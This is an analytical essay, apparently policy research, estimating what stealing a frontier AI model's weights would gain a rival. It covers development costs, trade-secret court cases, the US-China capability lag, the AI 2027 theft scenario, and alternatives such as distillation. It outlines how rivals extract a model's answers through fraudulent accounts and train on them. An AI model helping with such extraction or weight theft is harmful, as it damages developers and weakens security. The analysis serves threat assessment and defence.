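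Some of the research was also unrelated to the stolen model, because developers are always working on later ones. The table shows how these objections reduce the example model's $7.3 billion. The fractions are invented for illustration, since no developer has published the real ones.

| Assumption added at each step | Research compute avoided | Including the $0.7 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| The thief avoids everything in the OpenAI-based figure | $6.6 billion | $7.3 billion |
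| Half of the research served other or later models | $3.3 billion | $4.0 billion |
| The rival could have learned two-thirds of the rest from outside | $1.1 billion | $1.8 billion |
| The rival must repeat half of what remains to build its next model | $0.55 billion | $1.25 billion |

The intelligence agency in the example above would stop at the third row, and the AI company would go on to the fourth. Both save more than the cost of the final run, but far less than the owner's full research bill.

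### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek caused a public argument over this question when its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a model released in December 2024, gave a training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek said in the report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the full cost of creating the model.

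SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. That is nearly 300 times the notional rent for a single run, but the two figures are consistent because the larger one is the purchase price of all the company's hardware, which it could go on using for other models.

Other reasonable definitions give figures in between. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would cost about $82 million to buy at $40,000 each, the price assumed for the example model. If V3's final run made up the same share of R&D compute as final runs did at OpenAI or MiniMax, the R&D compute behind V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million.

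The $1.6 billion is the least useful of these numbers for estimating a thief's savings, because a rival that stole V3's weights would still need chips to run the model and would want more for its own research. The $5.6 million is a reasonable lower bound for a rival that already knew how to do the training run. A rival that didn't would probably save something closer to tens of millions, although that estimate relies on the same company-wide shares as before.

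### A ceiling on the savings

Whatever the replacement cost, a rival can't save money that it was never going to spend. Avoided cost counts as a gain only if the rival would have spent the money without the theft, and could have. In other words,

money saved ≤ the smaller of (replacement cost, what the rival would and could have spent)

Suppose the example model's replacement cost is $1.8 billion, and a rival had set aside $0.4 billion to train a weaker model. If the rival steals the example model and cancels its own project, it saves at most $0.4 billion. It also gains a better model than it would have had, but that gain has to be measured by what the rival can do with the model.

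Why a rival would not have spent the money also matters. If it could easily have afforded the $1.8 billion but chose not to spend it, the model was presumably worth less than that to the rival, and replacement cost overstates the value of the theft. If it lacked the money or the chips, we can infer little from its spending about what the model is worth to it. At MiniMax's reported $141 million a year, $1.8 billion is almost 13 years of R&D compute. A company in that position would save very little by stealing the model but might gain a great deal from having it.

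### How courts have counted avoided costs

American judges have faced the same question in lawsuits over stolen trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets an owner recover its own losses plus any "unjust enrichment" of the thief not already counted in those losses, or a reasonable royalty instead. Courts disagree about when unjust enrichment includes the development costs the thief avoided.

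The Second Circuit's *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius Ltd. v. TriZetto Grp., Inc.* (2023) concerned Facets, a software platform that TriZetto sells to health insurers. Syntel, a former subcontractor, used TriZetto's trade secrets to compete for work on customers' Facets systems. TriZetto had spent over $500 million developing the platform. Its expert counted $284,855,192 of this, spent from 2004 to 2014 and excluding research that clients had paid for, and the jury awarded the full amount as avoided costs.

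The appeals court threw out that award. Syntel had made only $823,899 in profit from the work at issue, and an expert for TriZetto put TriZetto's lost profits at $8.5 million. TriZetto still had its secrets and was making money from them, and an injunction barred Syntel from using them again. The court held that TriZetto had therefore suffered no further harm that would justify an award of avoided costs. It sent the case back for the trial judge to consider two other awards, including a royalty of $142 million that the jury had set at half of the avoided costs.

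The ceiling rule leads to a similar result. The trial judge had defined avoided costs as what Syntel would have had to spend to achieve the same result without the secrets, but the $285 million was what TriZetto had spent to build a whole platform. Syntel sold services and never developed a competing product, and TriZetto routinely let other service companies use the same materials, often for free. It is hard to believe that Syntel would have spent $285 million to earn less than $1 million.

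The court's reasoning, however, was about harm to the owner, so it is a limited guide to what a stolen secret is worth to the thief, who can gain a great deal without hurting the owner at all. The judges left room for counting avoided costs in other cases, for example where a thief uses the secret to develop a competing product, destroys the secret's value, or can't be stopped from profiting further. A foreign government that copies a model's weights could easily meet the last condition, since an American injunction is unlikely to make it delete them.

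Other appeals courts have been more generous to owners under state laws with similar wording. In *Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services* (2020), the Seventh Circuit upheld $140 million in avoided costs because the secrets gave Tata a "significant head start", even though Epic had suffered no economic harm. In *PPG Industries v. Jiangsu Tie Mao Glass* (2022), the Third Circuit upheld $8.8 million, also without proof of actual loss. The Second Circuit declined to follow either decision.

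*Motorola Solutions v. Hytera Communications* (2024) is closer to what an AI company would fear. According to the Seventh Circuit, the Chinese radio maker Hytera was struggling to develop digital radios comparable to Motorola's and decided to steal trade secrets and code to "leapfrog" it. Hytera recruited a Motorola engineer in Malaysia by offering him shares later worth about $2.5 million, and he helped it hire others. Hytera then sold radios that competed with Motorola's, whereas Syntel had never sold competing software.

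According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd*, the court upheld $135.8 million in compensation for the trade secrets and $271.6 million in punitive damages, which is double the compensation and the most the Act allows. It also ordered a separate $136.3 million copyright award to be recalculated and substantially reduced. Law360's *7th Circ. Ruling Muddies Split on Trade Secret Damages* (2024) argues that the decision made the disagreement over avoided costs less clear.

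Hytera's later products show why stolen know-how can be worth more than one product's development cost. The U.S. District Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) found that a newer range of Hytera radios was built on the same foundation and still benefited from Motorola's solutions to engineering problems. It ordered Hytera to pay $59.3 million in unpaid royalties on that range, plus $11.2 million in interest. Hytera had taken code and hired engineers, so the case is a better analogy for stealing an AI developer's methods than for copying its weights alone.

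Criminal courts can use development cost differently, to estimate the victim's loss when sentencing. The US sentencing guideline for theft and fraud bases the recommended sentence partly on that loss. Under its long-standing commentary, judges in trade secret cases may estimate the loss from the cost of developing the information or from the fall in its value caused by the crime. The two estimates can differ greatly. In TriZetto's case, the development cost would run to hundreds of millions of dollars, while the fall in value might be close to zero, because the appeals court found that Facets had become more valuable since the theft. Judges use the thief's gain instead only when there is a loss but they can't reasonably determine it.

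The same choice arises for AI research. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. According to the Justice Department, he had copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. The jury had to decide whether the material contained trade secrets, which by law must have some economic value because they are secret, but it did not have to price them. Google kept its copies and could still use them, so an estimate based on development cost would probably be much higher than one based on the value Google lost.

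## How many months of lead time would a theft erase?

Representative Khanna has warned that one theft could wipe out the American lead over China. Whether he is right depends on how far behind China is, how soon it could put the stolen model to use, and whether it could build on the model or only run it.

### Measuring a lead

The simplest method compares release dates. An analyst takes the rival's best model and counts the months since the leader first released a better one. "Better" usually means a higher score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks.

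Since one benchmark covers only a few skills, Epoch AI combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese score and counted how long ago the best American score was last at or below it, treating scores within one point as equal. Through the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap was never shorter than four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just as a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

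The index also allows a calculation from scores alone:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points the frontier gains per year

Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out.

Both methods can be tried on Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Epoch AI scored it at 157.3, and the best American model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. The first American model to pass K3's level was GPT-5.4 Pro, on 5 March. The table shows the lags these scores imply.

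| How the lag is counted | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Release dates, on the day K3 came out | 4.4 months |
| Index points, against Claude Fable 5 | 4.4 months |
| Index points, against the frontier's trend line | 5.2 months |
| Release dates, on 1 September 2026 | 5.9 months |

The last figure is higher because a gap measured by dates grows every day until the rival releases a better model, and no Chinese model in the data had overtaken K3 by September.

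The exact match in the first two rows is partly luck. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 1.2 points more than K3, just outside the one-point margin. If K3 had scored a quarter of a point higher, the two would have counted as equal, and the lag, measured from GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, would have been 2.8 months. K3's score is uncertain by much more than a quarter of a point. Its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which gives a lag of 2.4 to 6.6 months even if Claude Fable 5's score is exactly right.

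The two methods can also give different average lags. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months, counted by dates, and by eight index points. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, eight points is almost seven months. The estimates probably differ partly because the frontier was moving faster than its trend. It rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 161.7 in late April, a rate of about 18 points a year, so dividing by 14 overstates the time.

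A third method uses task time horizons. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The lag is the number of doublings between the leader's and the rival's horizons multiplied by the doubling time. As an illustration, if horizons double every four months and the leader's model manages eight-hour tasks while the rival's manages two-hour ones, the rival is two doublings, or eight months, behind. The doubling time has to be recent. Epoch AI notes that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024, so an older rate would make the rival look further behind than it is.

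Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a gap of around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. We can't convert either figure into months without knowing how fast the underlying score rises. Kimi K3's index score was only 3.2 per cent below Claude Fable 5's, but that gap amounted to a lag of more than four months.

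### How far behind are Chinese developers?

In spring 2025, The Cipher Brief reported expert estimates of 7 to 10 months. A year later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months in its own technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

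DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed about which American models V4 matched. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek compared it with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI's private tests placed it closer to the older GPT-5. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda and points out that an independent index contradicts CAISI's claim that the gap is widening. But Epoch AI's scores support CAISI's assessment of V4. The model scored 149.2, within a point of GPT-5 and far below GPT-5.4's 156.5.

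V4 also shows how much the measured lag can depend on the day of comparison. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro one day before V4. V4's lag, measured in index points, was eight months against the previous American leader and almost 11 months against GPT-5.5 Pro.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, put the United States' lead over China at six to nine months. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, many commentators concluded that the lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught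 up in frontier AI".

Opus 4.8 was not the best American model by then, though. Treating K3 as equal to Claude Fable 5 gives a lag of five weeks, the time between their releases, but the five-point difference in their index scores implies more than four months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought K3 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 fell from third place in the rankings in July to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch AI estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests the gap could reach nine months because Chinese developers were losing access to rented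 chips and American companies were making distillation harder. The nine-month figure is speculation, but it fits the view in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that America's much larger stock of computing power helps to sustain its lead.

Most 2026 estimates of the lag that are based on broad testing fall between four and eight months. Six months seems a reasonable central figure for late 2026.

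### Why the measured gap may be wrong

Developers can tune their models to do well on well-known tests. *GLM-5.3*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes this as standard practice and says many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they lag. SPAR (2026), a research programme on AI safety, found that developers' own scores averaged five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. So the effect of tuning may partly cancel out when both scores come from the developers, but not when an analyst compares one side's own scores with independent scores for the other.

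The measured gap between the US and China also depends on the choice of tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for K3. However, K3 scored almost four points lower than Sol on Epoch AI's index. According to SPAR, the gap varies nearly fivefold depending on the metric.

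Some of that variation is real, because a rival can be close behind in one field and far behind in another. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 nearly level with the top American models in mathematics but well behind in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) likewise found K3 significantly below the newest American models at cyber tasks. A government that wants a model for hacking might therefore gain more months from a theft than the general index suggests.

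National gaps also compare the best model from any Chinese company with the best from any American one, but the company that steals a model may not be its country's leader. When MiniMax released M3 on 1 June 2026, the leading Chinese model was a little under six months behind by Epoch AI's scores, while M3 was nearly ten months behind. The same stolen file would save MiniMax more time than it would save Moonshot, if MiniMax could use it equally well.

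All these comparisons are between released models, but a thief inside a company's network could take one that nobody outside has seen. The Cipher Brief argues that these internal models are the real frontier and the likelier target. The rival has unreleased models of its own, so we have to correct for both:

true gap = public gap + leader's delay before release − rival's delay before release

Suppose the public gap is six months, the leader tests each finished model for three months before releasing it, and the rival releases each model one month after finishing it. The real gap is then eight months. If the leader instead released its models immediately and the rival waited three months, the real gap would be three months. These delays are invented, and outsiders rarely know the real ones.

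### From the gap to the months gained

Let *G* be the number of months by which the stolen model is ahead of the rival's own best at the time of the theft. Let *A* be the adaptation time, the months between the theft and the first effective use. Without the theft, the rival would have kept improving during those *A* months, so at first use

months gained = *G* − *A*

Suppose the example model scores seven index points more than the rival's best. At 14 points a year, *G* is six months. If the rival steals the model on 1 January and needs two months to get it working, it has the model in use on 1 March. It would have reached the same level by itself on 1 July, so it gains four months. (This case and the sums that follow from it are illustrative.)

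If adaptation takes six months or longer, the rival gains no time, although it may still save the cost of a training run. Because the formula subtracts one uncertain number from another, its result is less certain than either. A gap of four to eight months and an adaptation time of one to four months would give a gain of zero to seven months.

Strictly, the calculation should use the rival's rate of progress instead of the frontier's, because we want to know how soon the rival would have gained those seven points without the theft. From DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to Kimi K3 in July 2026, the best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year, and at that rate seven points take seven months. If we start from Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 instead, the rate is 16 points a year and seven points take just over five months.

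### Does the gain last?

A rival that can only run the stolen model has a temporary advantage. In the example, the rival's own work would have added 2.3 points by 1 March, so the stolen model is 4.7 points better than the model the rival would otherwise have had. That difference shrinks to zero by 1 July, and over those four months it averages only about 2.3 points.

The shift may last if the rival can also build on the model, either by training it further or by using it to produce training data and speed up research on a successor. The table continues the example and shows how many months the rival is behind the leader, assuming that both sides would otherwise improve at the same pace.

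| Months after the theft | No theft | Can only run the model | Can build on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Even a perfect theft leaves the rival two months behind, because the leader keeps making progress until the rival can first use the stolen model. On these assumptions, Khanna's warning holds only if the rival needs no time to adapt the model.

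The last column probably overstates the rival's gain. A rival may be six months behind because it takes about that long to learn the leaders' new methods and gather enough chips. Stolen weights don't provide chips, and they reveal only part of how to make the next model. If the rival still learns each later method when it would have without the theft, its own work catches up with the stolen model and the gain disappears. It keeps the four months only if the stolen model speeds up its later work.

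The leader may also react by speeding up. Suppose the frontier gains 18 points a year instead of 14 for the six months after the theft. That adds two points to the leader's lead, worth 1.7 months at the old pace. The thief is then further behind the leader, but still just as far ahead of where it would have been without the theft. If the leader instead releases a finished model early, it restores the lead that customers can see but doesn't change what either side has.

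Tighter security matters mainly because it can prevent the next theft. A rival that steals the leader's newest model every *N* months and takes *A* months to adapt it is never more than *N* + *A* months behind. With a theft every three months and two months of adaptation, its lag would range from two to five months. That is always shorter than its ordinary six-month lag, even if the rival could only run the stolen models. If security stretches the interval to a year, the rival falls back to the six-month lag between thefts. But strict security can slow research. If it makes the leader 10 per cent slower for a year, the leader loses another 1.2 months.

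### The theft in AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, forecasts such a theft. In it, China steals the weights of Agent-2 in early 2027. Agent-2 is the best model from OpenBrain, an invented name for the leading American company. Dean (2025) sets out the assumptions in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario.

Dean assumed that China would stay about six months behind America's internal models until the theft. He expected American companies to tighten security in 2026 enough to reliably stop criminal groups and most insiders from stealing weights, but not enough to stop a state. He also expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026. In his forecast, the US government discovers the theft within a month and helps OpenBrain secure its models, but protecting them against the most capable states takes about a year, even as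 a top government priority.

In the scenario, China then stays only two to three months behind through 2027, so the theft has erased three or four months of the lead. The formula gives the same result for a rival that starts six months behind, needs two to three months to adapt, and can build on what it took.

The scenario leaves out a second theft by China, a choice later described as a toss-up. One reason for leaving it out was that OpenBrain could quickly make another theft harder and slower by closing many of its data centres' fast internet connections, so that copying the much larger Agent-3 would take over three months. The other was that China had little left to gain. With a gap of two to three months and two months of adaptation, a second theft would gain it one month at most, and the slow copying would use up even that.

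This argument is weaker if AI progress accelerates as sharply as in the scenario. If the frontier moved five times as fast, at 70 points a year, one month would be worth 5.8 points, more than the 4.7-point advantage at first use in the earlier example. A second theft could therefore gain less time than the first but more capability. A researcher who commented on a draft of the scenario also came to doubt that slow connections would be enough. He guessed that China would have stolen at least part of a later model, because models might be smaller and easier to compress than the scenario assumed.

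The theft is set in early 2027, but some of the forecast can already be checked. The assumed gap of six months was close to what most testers found in 2026, although they compared released models and Dean meant internal ones. The merger of China's AI companies does not seem to be happening on schedule. In September 2026, The Korea Times still described Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as separate developers with competing models.

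The scenario's pace is harder to judge, because its steepest acceleration comes in 2027. Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced at a steady rate for the two years up to September 2026, with no sign of a further speed-up. At that rate, the two or three months separating China from OpenBrain after the theft would amount to 2.3 to 3.5 index points. The confidence interval for Kimi K3's score alone is five points wide, so outsiders might not be able to tell from benchmarks which side was ahead.

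## What could the rival get without stealing the weights?

A rival that doesn't steal a model can still download one whose developer has published the weights, pay to use the model it might have stolen, or train its own model on that model's answers. Any of these lowers the value of a theft, which is the stolen model's net benefit minus that of the best alternative. Net benefit here means what a rival gains from using a model minus what it pays to get and run it, excluding the cost of the break-in.

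Suppose, for illustration, that an organisation would gain $100 million a year from using the example model and pay $10 million a year to run it, for a net benefit of $90 million. A free open-weight model would bring in $80 million and cost the same to run, so its net benefit would be $70 million and the theft would be worth $20 million a year. If the organisation could also buy access to the example model for $15 million a year in total, its best alternative would be worth $85 million and the theft only $5 million. The calculation leaves out the $0.7 billion cost of the final training run because this organisation would never have paid for the run.

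### Downloading an open-weight model

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists what users get from an open-weight model. They can run it privately for the cost of the computing, adapt it to their own tasks, remove its safeguards, and keep it for good, since the developer can't withdraw it. Stolen weights give a thief the same freedoms, so a theft mainly adds better performance.

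How much better depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months for January to May 2026, but it uses a generous rule for catching up. Because the index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. If the open model's central score has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months.

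Epoch AI also warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month gap into one of nearly eight months. But private tests may exaggerate the gap, since testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may not run them at full quality.

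AISI measured the lag in hacking skills. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, the hardest of which require ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model five months older. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

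AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack active defenders, so neither model had to avoid detection. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, which probably makes them look slightly worse than they are.

The larger problem is that the closed models in these comparisons came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. Open models matched the earlier closed models in four to seven months, but we can't assume they will match these jumps as quickly.

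More recent results are near the upper end of AISI's range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matches AISI's result for GLM-5.2's cyber skills, but finds the model's overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's, which was six months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, adds a test in which models reason about photographs of furniture assembly.

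| What the test covers | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Epoch AI) | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| General tests (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
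| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | Best available, September 2026 | About 7 months |

These lags are close to the overall gap between Chinese and American models, which isn't surprising, since many of the best open models are Chinese. A leading Chinese developer therefore gains little from other companies' open models. Those models matter much more to organisations without a good model of their own.

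MiniMax's own model, M3, was nearly ten months behind the frontier on 1 June 2026, but the company could download Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's data that spring. If MiniMax had stolen a frontier model that day, it would have gained about six months over the best model it could already run, even though its own researchers might have needed ten months to match the stolen model. A government with no AI industry could also have downloaded K2.6.

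A stolen model can lose most of its value as soon as a comparable open model is released. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July 2026. By 21 August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) treated it as an open model that could do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. On Epoch AI's general index, K3 scores about a point higher than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Someone who had stolen either of those models in June would have had little advantage left in general use by August, though they might have kept an edge in fields where K3 is weaker, such as hacking.

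Open models can also be much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. An organisation that had stolen Opus would pay for its own chips instead of Anthropic's prices, so it might save less by using DeepSeek, but it might still prefer DeepSeek for routine work.

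### Paying to use the model

A rival that only wants a model's answers can often buy them. The developer runs the model on its own chips and charges by the token, so the customer needs neither the weights nor a data centre. In AISI's tests, a 100-million-token attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, the $10 million that a level 4 operation could spend on a theft would buy about 118,000 attempts, and the money spent on the example model's final training run would buy more than eight million.

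American developers try to block users in China. ASIS International reports that a House Foreign Affairs Committee investigation found Chinese users and companies kept their access even after developers tightened their controls. Unauthorised access is less dependable than an ordinary subscription, but a rival could still use it instead of stealing the weights.

Customers get the model's full ability only for requests the developer allows. AISI notes that a developer can monitor what users ask, block dangerous requests and ban accounts. The developer can also change or withdraw the model, so a customer can't count on having the same model next year, or on having any access during a conflict between the two countries.

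Paid access has a more basic problem for a foreign intelligence service that wants to sort intercepted documents, because the service would have to send them to an American company. However cheap paid access is, it is hardly an alternative to theft for that service. An open-weight model is an alternative, because the service can run it on its own computers. Theft is worth most to a rival that needs this kind of control and also needs abilities that no open model has.

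Customers also see less of a model's reasoning than someone who holds the weights, who can read all of it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that many American developers hide the step-by-step reasoning their models produce before answering, so that competitors can't train on it.

### Training on another model's answers

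In the simplest kind of distillation, a developer sends many questions to one model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to predict the answers token by token.

Originally, distillation meant something richer. When a model chooses its next token, it first gives every possible token a probability. If the developer can see all these probabilities, it can train the student to match them by minimising

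loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

where the sum runs over every possible next token. With only the finished text, the developer knows which token the teacher chose, and the loss shrinks to −log of the student's probability for that one token. For example, the teacher might give one word a probability of 60 per cent and another 35 per cent, but the text shows only the word it picked. A developer could recover some of this by asking the same question many times. A thief with the weights can calculate every probability directly for any text it likes, so stolen weights can make a better teacher than a paid service does.

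According to CNAS, the teacher can also write practice problems, filter errors out of the student's training data, or grade the student's attempts at hard tasks. Grading is especially useful when it is hard to tell whether an answer is right, for example after a model has translated a large program into another programming language.

A model trained on another model's answers can pick up some skills almost completely and others poorly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller "student" models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, R1 scored 97.3 per cent and the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9 per cent. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent and the same student scored 33.8 per cent. Even a student with 32 billion parameters, close to the 37 billion that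 R1 uses for each token, scored 62.1 per cent on GPQA.

Epoch AI adds that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks they were trained for but worse elsewhere, especially on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model probably also needs large-scale reinforcement learning. The rival would still have to build the practice tasks and pay for that training, and it can't distil a model it can't query.

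### How much computing does distillation save?

Epoch AI asked whether distillation and other shortcuts could make up for having only a tenth of a leading company's computing power. It guessed, with little confidence, that distillation makes the gap several times smaller but doesn't close it.

The evidence behind the guess is uneven. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers used other methods besides distillation, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was probably distilled from a larger model and may have several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing the two preferred GPT-5 only about 56 per cent of the time. Epoch AI admits that the first example measures training data and the second parameters, and that neither converts neatly into training compute.

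If distillation cut the compute for the example model's final run by a factor of three to five, the cost would fall from $0.7 billion to between $0.14 billion and $0.23 billion. This estimate is illustrative, and the cheaper model might still lack some of the original's abilities.

The answers could cost very little. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude. At the $85 per 100 million tokens in AISI's tests, those would cost $85,000. The real bill was probably higher, because newly written answers usually cost far more per token than the text an agent rereads as it works. Even at a hundred times the price, the total would be $8.5 million.

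If Chinese developers have been distilling American models, their benchmark scores already include whatever they gained from it. Subtracting that gain from the six-month gap between Chinese and American models would count it twice.

If American companies managed to stop distillation, the gap would probably widen, and stealing the weights would become more valuable. Rivals could then have more reason to attack the servers where the weights are stored.

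### What American companies and agencies allege

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said early in 2026 that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, were distilling their models on a large scale. Anthropic alleged that those three had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that these exchanges contain 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS also reports that one network used more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

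Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to train R1. Split equally among the three companies, the extracted tokens would give each one 50 billion to 133 billion, or 8 to 21 times as many. That is closer to one order of magnitude, whereas CNAS claims that the extracted tokens would exceed the R1 figure by "orders of magnitude" even when divided among the companies. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, so the split was far from equal. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek and Moonshot would have had about 28 billion to 75 billion tokens between them.

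In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander". According to ASIS International, the memo said that distillation lets foreign developers release models that seem to perform comparably on "select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost.

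On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction. According to CyberScoop, the agencies took the scale of the effort as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy.

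### Does distillation explain how Chinese developers keep up?

Counting tokens can't show how much a rival gains, because the same number of answers may help one developer a lot and another very little. CNAS infers the benefit partly from the effort involved, arguing that running such campaigns would be "a remarkable strategic error" for these companies if the campaigns weren't helping them.

I think this shows that the companies expected some benefit, but not that the benefit was large. If the answers cost a few million dollars or less, even a small improvement would be worth buying. CNAS also cites remarks by Chinese researchers about relying on "shortcuts", and points out that China has few companies selling expert-written training data and practice tasks. Both are consistent with distillation being important, but we can't use either to estimate how many months or how much compute it saved.

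A direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and compare the results. But CNAS explains that outside analysts have neither the starting model nor the developer's own data, and that the distilled data is spread across several American companies. The training runs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. By the time anyone had the answer, developers might be using different methods.

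Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this pattern if programming and science are easier to distil, but Chinese developers could also be putting more of their limited resources into skills that customers will pay for. CNAS concludes that we can't tell these explanations apart without information that only the developers have.

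CNAS nevertheless considers distillation a significant strategic threat, and it may be right, but that view doesn't give us a number for estimating what theft is worth. Epoch AI's figure of a several-fold saving is more useful here, as long as we allow for its uncertainty.

### Are the weights worth stealing at all?

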